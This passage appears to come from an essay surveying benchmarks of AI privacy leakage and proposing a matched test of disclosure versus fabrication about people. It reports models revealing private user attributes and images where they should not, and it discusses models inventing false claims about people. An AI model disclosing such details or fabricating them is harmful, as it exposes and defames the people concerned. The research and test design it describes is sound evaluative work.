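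*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models that remember earlier conversations. Each invented user had more than 100 personal attributes, and the tasks included writing to a landlord and applying for a loan. The same attribute can be necessary for one task and improper to reveal in another. According to the abstract, leading models wrongly revealed up to 69% of attributes.

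Training on such decisions can help a great deal. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model leaked about 26% of attributes at least once after 48 CIMemories tasks. Training it to judge each context kept that figure below 5%. Other training can undo this restraint. *Privacy Collapse* found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it disclose private details where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

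Models often fail even when they contain the information needed to behave well. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) found that the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B indicated whether sharing a fact was appropriate. The model still disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios and followed the norm in the rest. The scenarios were balanced, so if half of them required withholding the information, the model leaked it in about 85 of those 100. If a company found such a model leaking the teacher's diagnosis, explaining the norm again would help little. The company would need to train the model to act on the norm.

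Pictures seem to be harder still. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) uses pairs of similar cases, one in which an agent should share something and one in which it should not. Qwen3-VL-30B did well on questions about the norms but leaked images in over 90% of the cases where it should have shared none. GPT-5 leaked far fewer, though still many. In an average of 59% of image leaks, the agent attached the picture without describing it. The test covers sharing existing pictures, so it does not show whether a model would alter a photograph to undress somebody.

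Two newer tests cover situations closer to the teacher's. *PiSAs* (2026) studies agents that work for several users at once and counts facts that reach a user who should not see them. A larger share of these violations involved facts that were appropriate for the task but reached the wrong person, much as the sister's message might be fine to share with the school office but not with the parents. *HEAMS* (2026) tests what systems with memory disclose. It also questions them before and after a request to correct or delete something, which matters for fabrications because a retraction is of little use if the assistant repeats the error the following week.

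Most of these tests still focus on the system's users. CIMemories, for instance, measures whether an assistant reveals too much about its own user, so it does not cover the teacher when she appears in someone else's mailbox.

### The missing comparison

No published benchmark seems to compare disclosure and fabrication on matched prompts. AILuminate covers both privacy and defamation, but with different prompts, so a model's grades for the two could differ just because one set is harder. PersonQA measures mistakes in answers about people, not whether the user should have been given the correct answers. The sharing tests specify which facts are private but usually do not cover what happens when the model makes one up.

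A direct test would need invented people with invented records, so that the testers know what is true. They could give a model search results in which one woman has a theft conviction and an otherwise identical woman has none, and ask about both in the same words. They would count how often the model revealed the true conviction, invented a false one or refused a harmless question, and check whether it refused more often for the woman with the record. They could also add a news report, a comic story and a sexual story about each woman, using DeflectBench's method of holding the claim constant while changing the framing.

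The testers would have to repeat the questions with search switched off, because a model may be less careful when it answers from memory than when it has a page to read. Invented people would not work for this test, since no model has memorised anything about them. Testers could first train a small research model on the invented records, but a commercial model might behave differently with a real teacher it has partly memorised from an old newspaper.
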